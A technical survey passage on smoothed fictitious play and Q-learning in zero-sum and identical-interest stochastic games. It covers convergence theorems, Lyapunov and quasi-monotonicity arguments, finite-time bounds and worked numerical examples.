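Both convergence theorems assume that the game is ergodic, meaning that play can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of stages whatever the players do. The theorems don't cover games that meet only the weaker condition that some sequence of actions leads to each state, though this might be enough because smoothing keeps every action in use.

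For ergodic identical-interest games, Baudin and Laraki proved that the recorded frequencies approach the set of regularized stationary equilibria with probability one. This holds for any fixed β and whether or not the players know the game. The value estimates converge to a single limit, though the frequencies might keep drifting among the equilibria that have those values.

The result for ergodic zero-sum games is weaker. If the players start from matching values, the frequencies approach the set of strategies from which no player can gain more than Dβ by deviating. The gain includes bonuses, and D is a constant that depends on the game. An exact regularized equilibrium requires β to go to zero.

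Baudin and Laraki describe these as results about time averages, and list convergence of the players' current behaviour as an open question. For identical-interest games, their proof seems to imply that the mixed actions from which players currently draw approach the same set of equilibria as the time averages. This is because the recorded frequencies equal the smoothed best responses to them at every limit point, and smoothed best responses change continuously. The argument fails for exact best responses, which can jump.

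### Why identical-interest games need a different proof

Shapley's contraction relies on the unique minimax value of a zero-sum stage game, but an identical-interest stage game may have several equilibrium values. Suppose both players earn 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left, and 0 otherwise. Both matching pairs are equilibria. If each player has mostly seen the other choose left, both will keep choosing left, and the state is worth 1 to them. If they had mostly seen right, it would be worth 2. The contraction argument therefore fails, because the same payoffs can lead to different values.

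Baudin and Laraki's *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) replaces contraction with the observation that the values hardly ever fall. This earlier paper deals with players who know the game and choose exact best responses. Since the payoffs are identical, one value u(s) serves for everyone. Let

g(s) = F(s, x(s), y(s)) − u(s)

be the amount by which the recorded behaviour earns more in the current stage game than the value estimate. The value u(s) moves in the direction of g(s), so it falls only when g(s) is negative. Let w be the smallest g(s) over all states.

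In the continuous-time version, u(s) changes at the rate βg(s). The stage-game payoff F(s, x(s), y(s)) changes for two reasons. The players shift towards their best responses, which raises the payoff because they all want the same thing. The values of later states also change, and this adds at least γβw. In the state where g is smallest, u(s) itself changes at the rate βw. Subtracting gives

dw/dt ≥ γβw − βw = −(1 − γ)βw.

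If w starts at −A, it therefore never falls below −A e^(−(1−γ)βt). Integrating this bound shows that after time t, u(s) can fall by a total of at most A e^(−(1−γ)βt)/(1 − γ). The values can rise at any time, but the bound on further falls tends to zero. This quasi-monotonicity implies that the values converge, since they are bounded.

The stage-game payoffs must have the same limits as the values, because otherwise the values would keep moving beyond any bound. Since the payoffs are bounded, the players' improvements can raise them only by a finite total amount. The gain still available from a best response must therefore go to zero, which leaves a stationary Nash equilibrium.

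In actual play, the players move simultaneously and in discrete steps. Each player's step would raise the common payoff if the others did not move, but two simultaneous steps can lower it. The loss is proportional to the product of the two steps, or about 1/n². The sum of these losses is finite, so the argument still holds.

This proof places few restrictions on how fast the values are updated. In the earlier paper, the value of a state is a weighted average of past stage-game payoffs, with weights between 0 and 1 that never increase. The condition on step sizes amounts to requiring that the weights have an infinite sum. Equal weights give value steps of 1/n, so the values update as fast as the frequencies. Weights of 1/n give steps of about 1/(n log n), so the values update on a separate, slower timescale. The proof covers both cases but does not allow steps larger than 1/n. Perkins had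 already proved convergence for a related scheme in 2013, but only with separate timescales and restrictions on the structure of the equilibria.

The smoothed scheme uses the same argument with F + τh in place of F. All players must increase the same function, so they need identical smoothing terms. Errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities can temporarily lower w, but Baudin and Laraki show that these errors decay fast enough to add only a finite amount to its total decrease. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) reports extending quasi-monotonicity to players who see only their own payoffs, in both classes of game.

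Players can converge and still do poorly. Baudin and Laraki call all players "globally optimizing" only in the sense that no single player can gain from any change of strategy. In the example with payoffs 2 and 1, players who begin on the left can stay there, and smoothing does little to help them leave at low temperatures. The theorem guarantees the best strategy only when there is a single player, and then only for the problem that includes the bonus.

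### Why zero-sum games need slower values

In a zero-sum game there is no common payoff that the players jointly push up. The proof instead follows the Lyapunov function from repeated zero-sum games, the total gain G(s) still available from smoothed best responses. Here the values keep changing the stage game, which can open up new gains, and Baudin and Laraki obtain a bound of the form

dG/dt ≤ −κG + Cβ + a vanishing error,

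where κ is a lower bound on how often the game visits each state and C depends on the game. The players' learning shrinks G, while the moving values push it up in proportion to β. The inequality allows G to settle anywhere up to about Cβ/κ. Once G is small, each stage game earns close to its minimax value, and Shapley's contraction brings the values close to equilibrium.

In continuous time, letting β decline to zero removes the error. For actual play, Baudin and Laraki suggest a doubling trick, in which players keep β fixed until G is small enough and then reduce β. Their earlier paper states a convergence theorem for such a procedure without smoothing, in which players halve β at times that can be computed in advance. Both players have to reduce β together.

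The constants are discouragingly large. In the earlier paper's version without smoothing, if all states update at once, the proof bounds what a player could still gain by switching in a stage game at 128Mβ/(1 − γ), where M is larger than any reward or starting value in absolute terms. Because no switch can gain more than 2M, the bound is informative at γ = 0.9 only if β is below about 0.0016. It may well be far too pessimistic, since the proof doesn't show that faster value updates cause errors of this size.

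### No guarantee of speed

Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, because stochastic approximation establishes only where the process ends up. Baudin and Laraki point out that the rate is an open question even for fictitious play in ordinary repeated games with identical interests.

Suppose the players have settled on fixed strategies under which the game leaves each of two states with probability 0.1 per stage, and let γ = 0.9. Only errors in the difference between the two states' values affect the players' choices, and these errors fall like n^(−0.28β). Halving them takes about 12 times as many stages if β = 1, and about 56 billion times as many if β = 0.1. In zero-sum games, a small β therefore gives a better guarantee about the limit but makes the limit practically unreachable. Starting with a large β and lowering it gradually helps at first, but later improvements become just as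 slow.

Some other methods have finite-time bounds. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved one in 2020 for zero-sum games in which each player adjusts her strategy in the direction that raises her own payoff, and one player learns more slowly than the other. Leonardos and colleagues proved one for identical-interest games. In both methods, players need to observe only their own actions and rewards. However, as Baudin and Laraki note, these results require the game to stop with positive probability at every stage, so that learning can proceed over many separate runs. They also guarantee only that the players come close to equilibrium at some point during learning, not that they stay there.

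### Players who keep their own values

The players need a shared value, but if they learn independently they may not start with one. For exact best responses, Baudin and Laraki proved that different starting values have no lasting harmful effect in identical-interest games or in team games, where the players' rewards differ only by constants. Discounting removes any disagreement beyond those constants, as in the zero-sum case.

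The same reasoning fills a small gap in the proof for the smoothed scheme. The proof assumes that the players' values are equal or opposite throughout, but if each player estimates rewards from her own noisy data, this will not hold even if it does at the start. The estimates converge to the true rewards, and the remaining disagreement should then fade in the same way.

The problem is harder when each player values a state by what she would earn from her own best response, as in Sayin and colleagues' scheme. Suppose that in one state both players receive 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, with no rewards afterwards. Player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads 90% of the time, so she expects 0.9. Player 2 believes that player 1 shows heads half the time, so she expects 0.5. In an earlier state, the players can either move to this one or take 0.6 each and stop. With γ =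 0.9 and unscaled rewards, player 1 values moving on at 0.81 and player 2 values it at 0.45. Player 1 therefore prefers to move on and player 2 prefers to stop, even though they always receive the same rewards.

In 2022 Baudin and Laraki named convergence of this kind of scheme in identical-interest games as an open problem. *(Smooth) Fictitious-play in identical-interest stochastic games with independent continuation-payoff estimates* (Zhang, Sayın and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves convergence under additional conditions, for both exact and smoothed best responses. It covers off-policy and on-policy versions. In reinforcement learning, off-policy methods learn the value of the best available behaviour, while on-policy methods learn the value of the behaviour actually followed.

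One approach is to restrict the game, either to symmetric games or to games with a single controller, whose action alone determines the transition probabilities. A single controller helps because the other players can't influence the next state, so their estimates of its value add the same amount to the payoff of each of their actions and don't affect their choices. Every stage game therefore has the same incentives as an identical-interest game in which all players use the controller's value estimates.

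The other route is to choose particular step sizes for which Zhang and colleagues can bound how quickly the stage games return to identical interests. The players then don't have to share their values. Baudin and Laraki's scheme works in these games with any fixed β and needs no restriction on who controls the transitions.

### Markov potential games

Identical-interest games belong to a larger class, Markov potential games, in which a single function gives the change in any player's total payoff when that player alone changes strategy. This extends the idea of a potential game by making the function account for how a player's actions affect future states as well as current rewards.

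Holler showed in 2020 that one exact version of this condition is restrictive, because it requires each player either to have no influence on the transitions or to have the same payoff function as the others up to a constant. Baudin and Laraki state that their convergence results extend to team games, where all players have the same payoff function up to a constant.

The problem is much easier if no player influences the transitions. The value of later states then adds the same constant to every payoff in a stage game, so each player can ignore it and use ordinary smoothed fictitious play on the immediate rewards, separately in each state. Neither this argument nor the previous one is enough on its own for games in which some players influence the transitions and others don't.

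## Smoothed responses by players who see only their own rewards

In all the schemes so far, players observe their opponents' actions. In payoff-based learning, a player sees only the current state, her own action and her own reward, so she can't count the opponent's actions or fill in a table of payoffs for pairs of actions. She may not even know that she has an opponent, a setting that Ozdaglar and colleagues call "minimal information". She can still compute a smoothed response without forecasting the opponent's play, because she only needs to know what each of her own actions is worth against that play, and she can learn this from her rewards.

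### One number per action

Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, turned this idea into a learning rule for repeated games. Player 1 keeps one number q(a) for each of her actions and applies the logit rule to these numbers instead of to expected payoffs. Let μ(a) be the probability that this gives to action a. After playing a and receiving the reward r, she changes only the number for that action:

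q(a) ← q(a) + (α/μ(a)) (r − q(a)).

The division by μ(a) makes up for the fact that she tries some actions less often than others. She plays a with probability μ(a), so if y is the opponent's current mixed action, the expected change in q(a) is

μ(a) · (α/μ(a)) · (u₁(a, y) − q(a)) = α (u₁(a, y) − q(a)).

She therefore updates her estimate for every action at the same expected rate α. Without the division, she would update the estimate for an action she plays 1% of the time at an expected rate of α/100.

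As the steps shrink, q(a) approximately follows dq(a)/dt = u₁(a, y) − q(a). In smoothed fictitious play, a player's belief ŷ about the opponent follows dŷ/dt = y − ŷ. Expected payoffs are linear in the belief, so the payoffs she computes from it satisfy

du₁(a, ŷ)/dt = u₁(a, y) − u₁(a, ŷ),

which is the same equation. A player who learns only from rewards thus ends up behaving as if she held a belief and smoothed her response to it. Her initial numbers may not match any possible belief, but the mismatch dies out exponentially in the time of the equation.

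Leslie and Collins proved that the players' strategies converge with probability one to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same payoff. They also point out that players who choose on the basis of such values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium requires player 1 to choose heads twice as often as tails. Both actions are then worth the same to her, so the logit response plays each half the time. At a Nash distribution where she chooses heads twice as often, heads must be worth τ log 2 more than tails.

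Other versions cover more games. Leslie and Collins let players learn at different rates and found that learning then converges in some games where the basic rule does not. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games* (2024) proves convergence for zero-sum and potential games in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others and adds up the payoffs. For stochastic games, one extension divides play into episodes of fixed length, while others keep stationary strategies and add estimates of the states' values.

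### How rarely a logit player tries an action

A player who sees only her own rewards learns about an action only by playing it, so the speed of learning depends on how small μ(a) can get. Suppose all her Q-values lie between −L and L. The numerator of the logit rule, exp(q(a)/τ), is then at least exp(−L/τ), and the denominator is a sum of |A| terms that are each at most exp(L/τ), where |A| is the number of her actions. Hence

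μ(a) ≥ exp(−2L/τ)/|A|.

In a stochastic game with rewards between −1 and 1, L can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, two actions and τ = 1, the bound is about 10⁻⁹, or one try in a billion visits to the state. Halving the temperature to 0.5 lowers the bound to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. But τ = 1 isn't much use either, because the smoothing error bound τ log|A|/(1 − γ) is 6.9 in a game whose values lie between −10 and 10.

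In this worst case, one action looks as bad as possible and the other as good as possible. A player can't rule it out in advance, so convergence proofs have to allow for it. Dividing by μ(a) keeps the average speed of learning constant but doesn't remove the problem, because it makes rare updates very large and the variance of an update grows like α²/μ(a).

### Decentralized Q-learning

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, extended individual Q-learning to stochastic games by adding one more number per state. Each player keeps a Q-value q(s, a) for each of her own actions and a value v(s). In state s she draws a from the logit response μ to the numbers q(s, ·), receives r and sees the next state s′. She then makes two updates:

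q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min{1, α_c/μ(a)} (r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a)),

v(s) ← v(s) + β_c (Σ μ(a) q(s, a) − v(s)),

where c counts the visits to state s. Capping the step at 1 keeps all the estimates between −L and L.

The value steps β_c must become ever smaller relative to α_c, as in the earlier two-timescale scheme. In that scheme, players kept estimates of the stage-game payoffs and could change them slowly. Players who see only their own rewards have no such estimates, because they don't know which of the opponent's actions produced a reward. But what the players learn affects the stage game only through v, so changing v slowly is enough. The Q-values then have time to settle near the payoffs against the opponent's recent play.

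The players keep separate values, so their stage games need not be zero-sum while they learn. Sayin and colleagues address this with a Lyapunov function like the one for exact best responses, and show that the stage games become zero-sum in the limit. As in the earlier model-free scheme, the step sizes can take the form c^(−p) for the Q-values and c^(−q) for the values.

The theorem has two versions. In the first, the temperature falls to a positive limit ε, and it is enough that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other. The value estimates end up within about

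ε log(|A¹||A²|) (3 − γ)/(1 − γ)²

of the equilibrium values, where |A¹| and |A²| are the players' numbers of actions. In the second version, the temperature falls to zero and the estimates converge to the exact equilibrium values. This requires that play can reach every state from every other whatever the players do. In both versions, the result about strategies concerns a weighted average of each player's past responses, which approaches an approximate or exact equilibrium. It doesn't cover the strategies the players are currently using. A player who follows the rule against an opponent with a stationary strategy also learns a best response in this sense, approximate or exact.

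The exact result requires extremely slow cooling. If the temperature fell too fast, rare updates would become so large that their noise wouldn't average out. The schedule that Sayin and colleagues propose is

τ_c = τ₁ / (1 + τ₁ p ρ log(c)/(4L)),

where τ₁ is the starting temperature and ρ is a constant below 2 − 1/p. They tested it on a randomly generated game with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, using p = 0.9, ρ = 0.7 and τ₁ = 0.07. With these settings, a million visits to a state lower the temperature only from 0.07 to 0.066, and halving it would take about 10⁹⁸ visits. In any feasible run, the players are therefore at a nearly fixed temperature. The guarantee for a temperature fixed at 0.07 allows an error of about 2.3, when values can only lie between −2.5 and 2.5.

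The simulated value estimates nevertheless came close to the equilibrium values in all states, which suggests that the theoretical bound is far too loose. A second simulation, for the version with a positive limit, started at a temperature of 45,000 and lowered it roughly in proportion to 1/c towards 0.0002. Under this schedule, players choose almost uniformly for the first thousand visits, so they learn about every action before they begin to favour any. At the limiting temperature, the error bound for the values is only about 0.007. Each simulation was run 20 times. Neither the theorem nor the simulations establish a rate of convergence.

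### Learning with the values held still

Chen and colleagues obtained finite-time bounds by changing the values only at intervals. Their scheme builds on Collins and Leslie's algorithm for repeated games in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*. In that algorithm, players store a strategy as well as Q-values and gradually move the strategy towards the smoothed response. Collins and Leslie showed that such play has the same limiting behaviour as smoothed fictitious play.

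In the version for stochastic games, each player stores a mixed action π(s), Q-values q(s, a) and a value v(s) for every state. Play proceeds in loops of K stages. At each stage, the player first updates her strategy in every state,

π(s) ← π(s) + β (σ(q(s)) − π(s)),

where σ is the logit response. She then draws her action from π in the current state and updates the Q-value for that state and action,

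q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α (r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a)).

The values v stay fixed throughout the loop, so each state has a fixed stage game. At the end of the loop, the player sets v(s) to Σ π(s)(a) q(s, a) in every state and begins the next loop from the current state. Each of the T loops approximates one step of Shapley's value iteration. Both players must use the same K so that they update their values at the same time.

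Chen and colleagues don't divide updates by action probabilities, so the Q-value of a rarely played action changes slowly. The strategies must change even more slowly for the Q-values to remain accurate. The strategy step size is therefore β = cα, where α is the Q-value step size and c is a small constant that depends on the temperature. Because the ratio is fixed, both step sizes can shrink at the same rate, which avoids the slowdown that separate timescales often cause.

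Valuing a state by the strategy actually in use also makes it easier to control the players' joint optimism. Suppose both players' Q-values are accurate. Each player's new value is then her expected reward plus γ times her old value of the next state, and the rewards cancel when the two players' values are added. This leaves

new v¹(s) + v²(s) = γ E[v¹(s′) + v²(s′)],

where v¹ and v² on the right are the old values. The largest sum of the players' values thus shrinks by a factor of γ in each loop, apart from errors in the Q-values. The earlier proofs showed that joint optimism dies out but not how fast.

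The bounds are on the Nash gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched strategy while the other's stayed fixed. They apply to the strategies in use at the end of learning, whereas the result for decentralized Q-learning is about averages. In a game with one state and payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected gap after K rounds is of order 1/K, plus a smoothing error of 2τ log|A|, where |A| is now the larger of the two players' action counts. Getting within ε of this smoothing error takes on the order of 1/ε rounds. In a stochastic game it takes about 1/ε² stages, up to logarithmic factors, and the smoothing error is proportional to τ log|A|/(1 − γ)². Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to stage games that are not exactly zero-sum.

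### What low temperatures cost

These rates treat the temperature as a constant. To get close to a true Nash equilibrium, players also have to make the smoothing error small, and the constants in the bounds then become enormous. For stochastic games, Chen and colleagues require the ratio of the step sizes to satisfy

c ≤ c_τ τ³ ℓ_τ² (1 − γ)² / (C |S| |A|²).

Here |S| is the number of states, C is a numerical constant and ℓ_τ is the smallest probability that a logit player can give to an action. The factor c_τ is ℓ_τ times the smallest long-run frequency of any state under strategies that give every action at least probability ℓ_τ. Therefore c can be at most of order τ³ℓ_τ³, and 1/c multiplies one of the error terms.

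A follow-up, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, gives the minimum probability explicitly. For stochastic games with rewards between −1 and 1, it is

ℓ_τ = 1 / (1 + (|A| − 1) exp(2/((1 − γ)τ))),

a slightly sharper form of the bound derived above. The follow-up also works out what this implies for a one-state game. To bring the expected Nash gap itself below ε, the bound on the number of rounds is of order

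log(1/ε) / (ε⁴ f³ min(f⁴, ε⁴)), with f = 1/((|A| − 1) exp(8 log|A|/ε) + 1).

With two actions and ε = 0.5, the factor f⁻⁷ alone is about 5 × 10³³.

The revised scheme remedies this by having players move their strategies towards a mixture that puts weight τ on the uniform distribution and 1 − τ on the logit response. Every action then keeps a probability of at least τ/|A|, which shrinks in proportion to τ instead of exponentially. The table compares how the error terms for stochastic games depend on temperature, leaving out logarithmic terms and factors that depend only on γ and the size of the game.

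| Source of error | Logit response alone (2023) | With added exploration (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few loops | (T/τ) ((1 + γ)/2)^(T−1) | T γ^(T−1) |
| Loops too short | (√K/τ) (1 − cα/2)^(K/2) | (K/τ) (1 − β)^K |
| Noise in the Q-values | L_τ √α / c | √α / τ^(3/2) |
| Strategies moving during learning | controlled by the limit on c | β/(ατ²) + β/τ |
| Smoothing and exploration | τ | τ |

In the table, L_τ measures how strongly the long-run frequencies of the states react to changes in strategy.

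With added exploration, the number of stages needed for a Nash gap of ε is of order ε⁻⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent follows from the last column, where the final term requires τ to be of order ε. The noise term then requires √α to be of order ε^(5/2), so α is of order ε⁵. The term β/(ατ²) requires β to be of order ε⁸, and (1 − β)^K becomes small only once K is well above 1/β. For a given γ, the number of loops adds only a logarithmic factor.

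A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. In the one-state example with two actions and ε = 0.5, the bound's explicit constants give more than 10²¹ rounds, even with the best choice of step sizes. For stochastic games, the same calculation with the factors of 1 − γ included gives a total number of stages that grows like (1 − γ)⁻²⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The length of each loop contributes (1 − γ)⁻²⁷, and the number of loops contributes the remaining factor. These are upper bounds on learning time, and actual play may be much faster.

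The follow-up also makes a stronger assumption. Its bounds require play to keep returning to every state, without a fixed period, under every pair of deterministic stationary strategies, while the 2023 bounds require this for only one pair of strategies. Under the weaker assumption, players might reach some state only through actions they rarely use, and visits to it could become exponentially rare at low temperatures.

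Faster payoff-based methods than smoothed responses are known for one-state zero-sum games. Methods based on mirror descent, which also shifts probability towards actions that earn more, come within ε of equilibrium after about ε⁻⁴ rounds. For stochastic games, Chen and colleagues cite a mirror-descent bound of order ε^(−9−ν), for some ν > 0, which looks slower than their own ε⁻⁸ bound. The two are not directly comparable, because the mirror-descent bound holds with high probability at every stage of play, while the ε⁻⁸ bound is an average for step sizes chosen to suit a target ε.

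### Three speeds and an ε-greedy strategy

Neither decentralized Q-learning nor the nested-loop approach has a guarantee for identical-interest games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, by Ahmed Said Donmez, Yuksel Arslantas and Muhammed Sayin, covers both classes with one rule, and allows more than two players if their interests are identical. Each player has an actor π(s), the reinforcement learning term for a stored strategy, and two critics, which are estimates used to improve that strategy. The fast critic is q(s, a) and the slow critic is v(s).

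The fast critic updates q as in decentralized Q-learning, dividing each update by the probability of the action played. The actor moves more slowly, towards a response to q, and the slow critic moves slowest, towards Σ π(s)(a) q(s, a). At stage k their step sizes are (k + 1)^(−ρ₁), (k + 1)^(−ρ₂) and 1/(k + 1) respectively, with 1/2 < ρ₁ < ρ₂ < 1. All three estimates change during play, so players don't have to agree on the length of a loop.

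The algorithm uses ε-greedy responses, although the abstract describes them as "smoothed best responses". The actor's target assigns probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| to the action with the highest Q-value and ε/|A| to each other action. With ε = 0.002 and three actions, every action has a probability of at least 1 in 1,500, whatever the payoffs.

The proof for identical-interest games depends on this substitution. It relies on quasi-monotonicity, the property that values hardly ever fall, which requires each step of the actor to raise the player's expected payoff according to q. No strategy with the same minimum probabilities earns more than an ε-greedy response, so a step towards that response can't lower the payoff, whereas a step towards a logit response can. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and τ = 0.5, the logit response plays the better action 88% of the time, so a player who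 currently plays it 95% of the time would move towards a lower payoff. Baudin and Laraki avoided this by adding the smoothing bonus to the common payoff, but their players had to know each other's past behaviour to compute the bonus.

The theorems state that, in the long run, no player can gain more than

2εR/(1 − γ)²

by changing strategy, where R is the largest absolute expected reward. This holds with probability one and for the strategies in current use. It requires every transition to have positive probability under every combination of actions, which is much stronger than the assumptions behind the other schemes. The identical-interest result also requires ρ₂ ≥ 3ρ₁/2 and ρ₁ + ρ₂ > 3/2. The paper only sketches the zero-sum proof, since it closely follows earlier ones.

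The identical-interest proof seems to need the additional condition ρ₂ > γ. Each player keeps her own values, so the players' payoff estimates can differ. The paper states that this difference shrinks like 1/k, but the recursion it uses gives a rate no better than k^(−(1−γ)). A player can always choose ρ₂ to satisfy the condition, and the simulations satisfy it with ρ₂ = 0.95 and γ = 0.8.

The theorems give no rate for the Nash gap, but the proof bounds how far the fast critic lags behind the true payoffs of the current stage game. This bound falls like k^(0.5−ρ₁). At the simulated value ρ₁ = 0.6, it shrinks only fivefold over ten million stages. The conditions for identical-interest games keep ρ₁ below 2/3, so no permitted value makes the bound shrink much faster.

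Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin tested the scheme on randomly generated games with three states, three actions per player, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.8. The zero-sum game had two players and the identical-interest game had three. With ε = 0.002, the theoretical limit on any player's gain is 0.1, and the largest conceivable gain is 5. They ran ten trials of ten million stages each. In both games, the largest gain available to any player, averaged over the trials, fell below 0.1. The results were comparable to those of decentralized Q-learning in the zero-sum game and of an existing method for Markov potential games in the identical-interest game.

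The comparison with decentralized Q-learning isn't quite like for like. That scheme has no actor, so the researchers measured the gap of its players' average play, which still includes their early, nearly random choices. They also used steps of 10/(k + 1) for their own slow critic but 1/(k + 1) for the values in decentralized Q-learning. At γ = 0.8, the larger steps make an error common to all states fade like k⁻² instead of k^(−0.2). Such an error doesn't affect the players' choices, but errors in the differences between states do, and larger steps remove those faster too.

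## Smoothed fictitious play in epochs of growing length

When players use stationary strategies, a state's value depends partly on itself because the players may return to that state later. Updating the values slowly controls this feedback, but the convergence proofs also require contraction for zero-sum games or quasi-monotonicity for identical-interest games.

Muhammed Sayin's 2022 scheme avoids this circularity by having players treat the infinite game as a series of finite games. The value of a state with ten stages left then depends only on play with nine or fewer left, so players can learn backwards from the end of the finite game. The convergence theorem covers games not covered by the results for stationary schemes, including some in which the players discount the future differently. However, players have to learn a separate strategy for each distance from the end, and they never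 get much practice at the longest distances.

### Epochs and distances

Epoch t has t stages, with no restart between epochs. At stage l of epoch t, d = t − l stages remain after the current one, and players store what they learn under the current state and d. At the fourth stage of epoch 6, for example, players reuse what they learned in the same state at the third stage of epoch 5, because d = 2 in both cases.

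For every state s and distance d, player 1 keeps a belief y_d(s) about player 2's mixed action, a table of stage-game payoffs Q_d(s, a, b), a value v_d(s), and a count c of earlier visits to s at that distance. When the game is in state s with d stages left, she takes four steps:

1. She draws her action from the smoothed best response to y_d(s) in the game with payoffs Q_d(s, a, b).
2. She records the expected payoff of this response against her belief as v_d(s).
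3. She sees player 2's action b, written as a vector, and updates her belief: y_d(s) ← y_d(s) + α_c (b − y_d(s)).
4. If d is at least 1, she updates the payoff of every pair of actions: Q_d(s, a, b) ← Q_d(s, a, b) + β_c [r¹(s, a, b) + γ₁ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v_{d−1}(s′) − Q_d(s, a, b)].

Here γ₁ is player 1's discount factor. At the last stage of an epoch, where d = 0, the payoffs are always the immediate rewards. The first stage of each epoch introduces a new distance, d = t − 1, for which players start with a uniform belief and use the immediate rewards as payoffs.

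Player 1 has to know the transition probabilities and her own rewards, and she has to see player 2's actions. She doesn't need to know player 2's rewards or discount factor. Both players must start and end their epochs together.

The value in step 2 leaves out the bonus for randomizing, so players don't need to know how their opponents smooth, unlike in Baudin and Laraki's scheme.

### Learning from the last stage backwards

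At the last stage of an epoch, no future value enters the payoffs, so the stage game of state s is the same in every epoch. Each time the players meet it, they play another round of ordinary smoothed fictitious play. If the rewards in s are zero-sum or identical, the results for repeated games apply, so the beliefs converge to a Nash distribution and v₀(s) converges to the expected payoff under that distribution.

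One stage earlier, player 1 moves Q₁(s, a, b) towards r¹(s, a, b) + γ₁ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v₀(s′). This target converges because v₀ does. The step sizes β_c sum to infinity, so the effect of Q₁'s initial value vanishes and Q₁ converges to the target's limit. The players are therefore learning a game whose payoffs change less and less.

Smoothed best responses vary continuously with the payoffs, so a small error in the payoffs causes only a small error in the choice probabilities. As the errors vanish, the beliefs follow the differential equation of the limiting game. If that game has a suitable Lyapunov function, the beliefs converge to a Nash distribution and v₁ converges too. The same argument then applies at distance 2 and, by induction, at every greater distance.

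The values don't have to move more slowly than the beliefs, because how the players act at distance 1 has no effect on v₀. Sayin requires α_c to shrink to zero, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. β_c only needs to shrink to zero with an infinite sum. The payoff update contains no noise when players know the transition probabilities, so large steps are harmless. Players could even replace Q_d with its target, and the argument would still work.

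However, small steps can slow convergence. With β_c = 1/(c + 1), Q_d is the plain average of all its past targets, including early, inaccurate ones. Suppose the error in v₀ after n epochs is 1/n, and learning at other distances adds no error of its own. Averaging then makes the error about (log n)/n at distance 1 and, after five rounds, about (log n)⁵/(120n) at distance 5. After 1,413 epochs, the error at distance 5 is about 167 times the error at distance 0, before discounting.

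Sayin notes that players who don't know the model can learn from observed transitions, as in the earlier model-free scheme, if β_c also has a finite sum of squares.

### One controller in each state

The backward argument is incomplete because only the last stage games are zero-sum or identical-interest by assumption. The earlier ones also contain future values, which may not sum to zero or be equal across players. Sayin fills this gap by assuming that each state has a single controller.

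Suppose player 1 controls the transitions in state s, so that P(s′ | s, a, b) depends on a but not on b. In the limit, the stage-game payoffs at distance d are

Q¹(s, a, b) = r¹(s, a, b) + g₁(a),

Q²(s, a, b) = r²(s, a, b) + g₂(a),

where gᵢ(a) is player i's discounted expected value of the next state after player 1 chooses a. Player 2 can't influence g₂(a). For any given a, it adds the same amount to the payoff of each of her actions, so it has no effect on her choice, smoothed or exact.

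We can therefore replace g₂(a) with any function of a without changing how either player behaves. If the rewards in s sum to zero, we replace it with −g₁(a), and the game becomes zero-sum with payoffs r¹ + g₁ and −(r¹ + g₁). If the rewards are identical, we replace it with g₁(a), and both players get r¹ + g₁. With more than two players and identical rewards, we make the same replacement for every player except the controller.

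Games related in this way are strategically equivalent. The usual definition also allows rescaling a player's payoffs, which would change her effective temperature, but Sayin's argument needs only the added terms.

Player 2's discount factor enters the stage game only through g₂(a), which doesn't affect behaviour in this state. The argument therefore still holds if the players have different discount factors. The same is true in states that player 2 controls, with the roles reversed.

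### A worked example

Take matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, where player 1 wins if the coins match. If she shows heads, the game moves to a state worth 1 to her, and if she shows tails, it moves to a state worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.9, so heads earns her an extra 0.9 whatever player 2 does. Her stage-game payoffs are:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
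| Player 1 shows heads | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 | 1 |

In the game without smoothing, if player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 0.1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. She is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which gives q = 0.275.

Now let player 1 show heads with probability p. Player 2 expects an immediate reward of 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. The next state depends only on player 1's coin, so it adds the same amount to player 2's expected payoff from either choice. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between heads and tails at p = 0.5, whatever her discount factor. The better state that follows when player 1 shows heads doesn't change how player 1 plays, but player 2 has to show heads less often to stop player 1 from always choosing heads.

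With logit responses at τ = 0.1, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.524 and player 2 with probability 0.277. A player using logit responses chooses tails more often than heads only if tails has the higher expected payoff. For player 2, this requires player 1 to show heads slightly more than half the time.

The players' values need not sum to zero. Suppose the state that follows heads is worth −1 to player 2, the state that follows tails is worth 0 to her, and her discount factor is 0.5. Without smoothing, the matching-pennies state is then worth 0.45 to player 1 and −0.25 to player 2. These values sum to 0.2, and this imbalance carries over into the payoffs of any state that leads to this one. A proof that required opposite values would fail here, but one that uses strategic equivalence still works if the earlier state also has a single controller.

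### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to stochastic games with turn-based controllers, in which a single player controls the transitions in each state. The controller can differ from state to state. All players still act at every stage and can affect the rewards. In each state, the rewards must be either zero-sum between two players or identical for any number of players. A two-player game can mix the two kinds, with matching pennies in one state and a shared task in another. Each player maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, using her own discount factor.

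Under these conditions, for every fixed distance d, the beliefs and payoff estimates converge with probability one. The limit is a Nash distribution of the finite game with d + 1 stages, in which each player's strategy in every state and at every distance is a smoothed best response.

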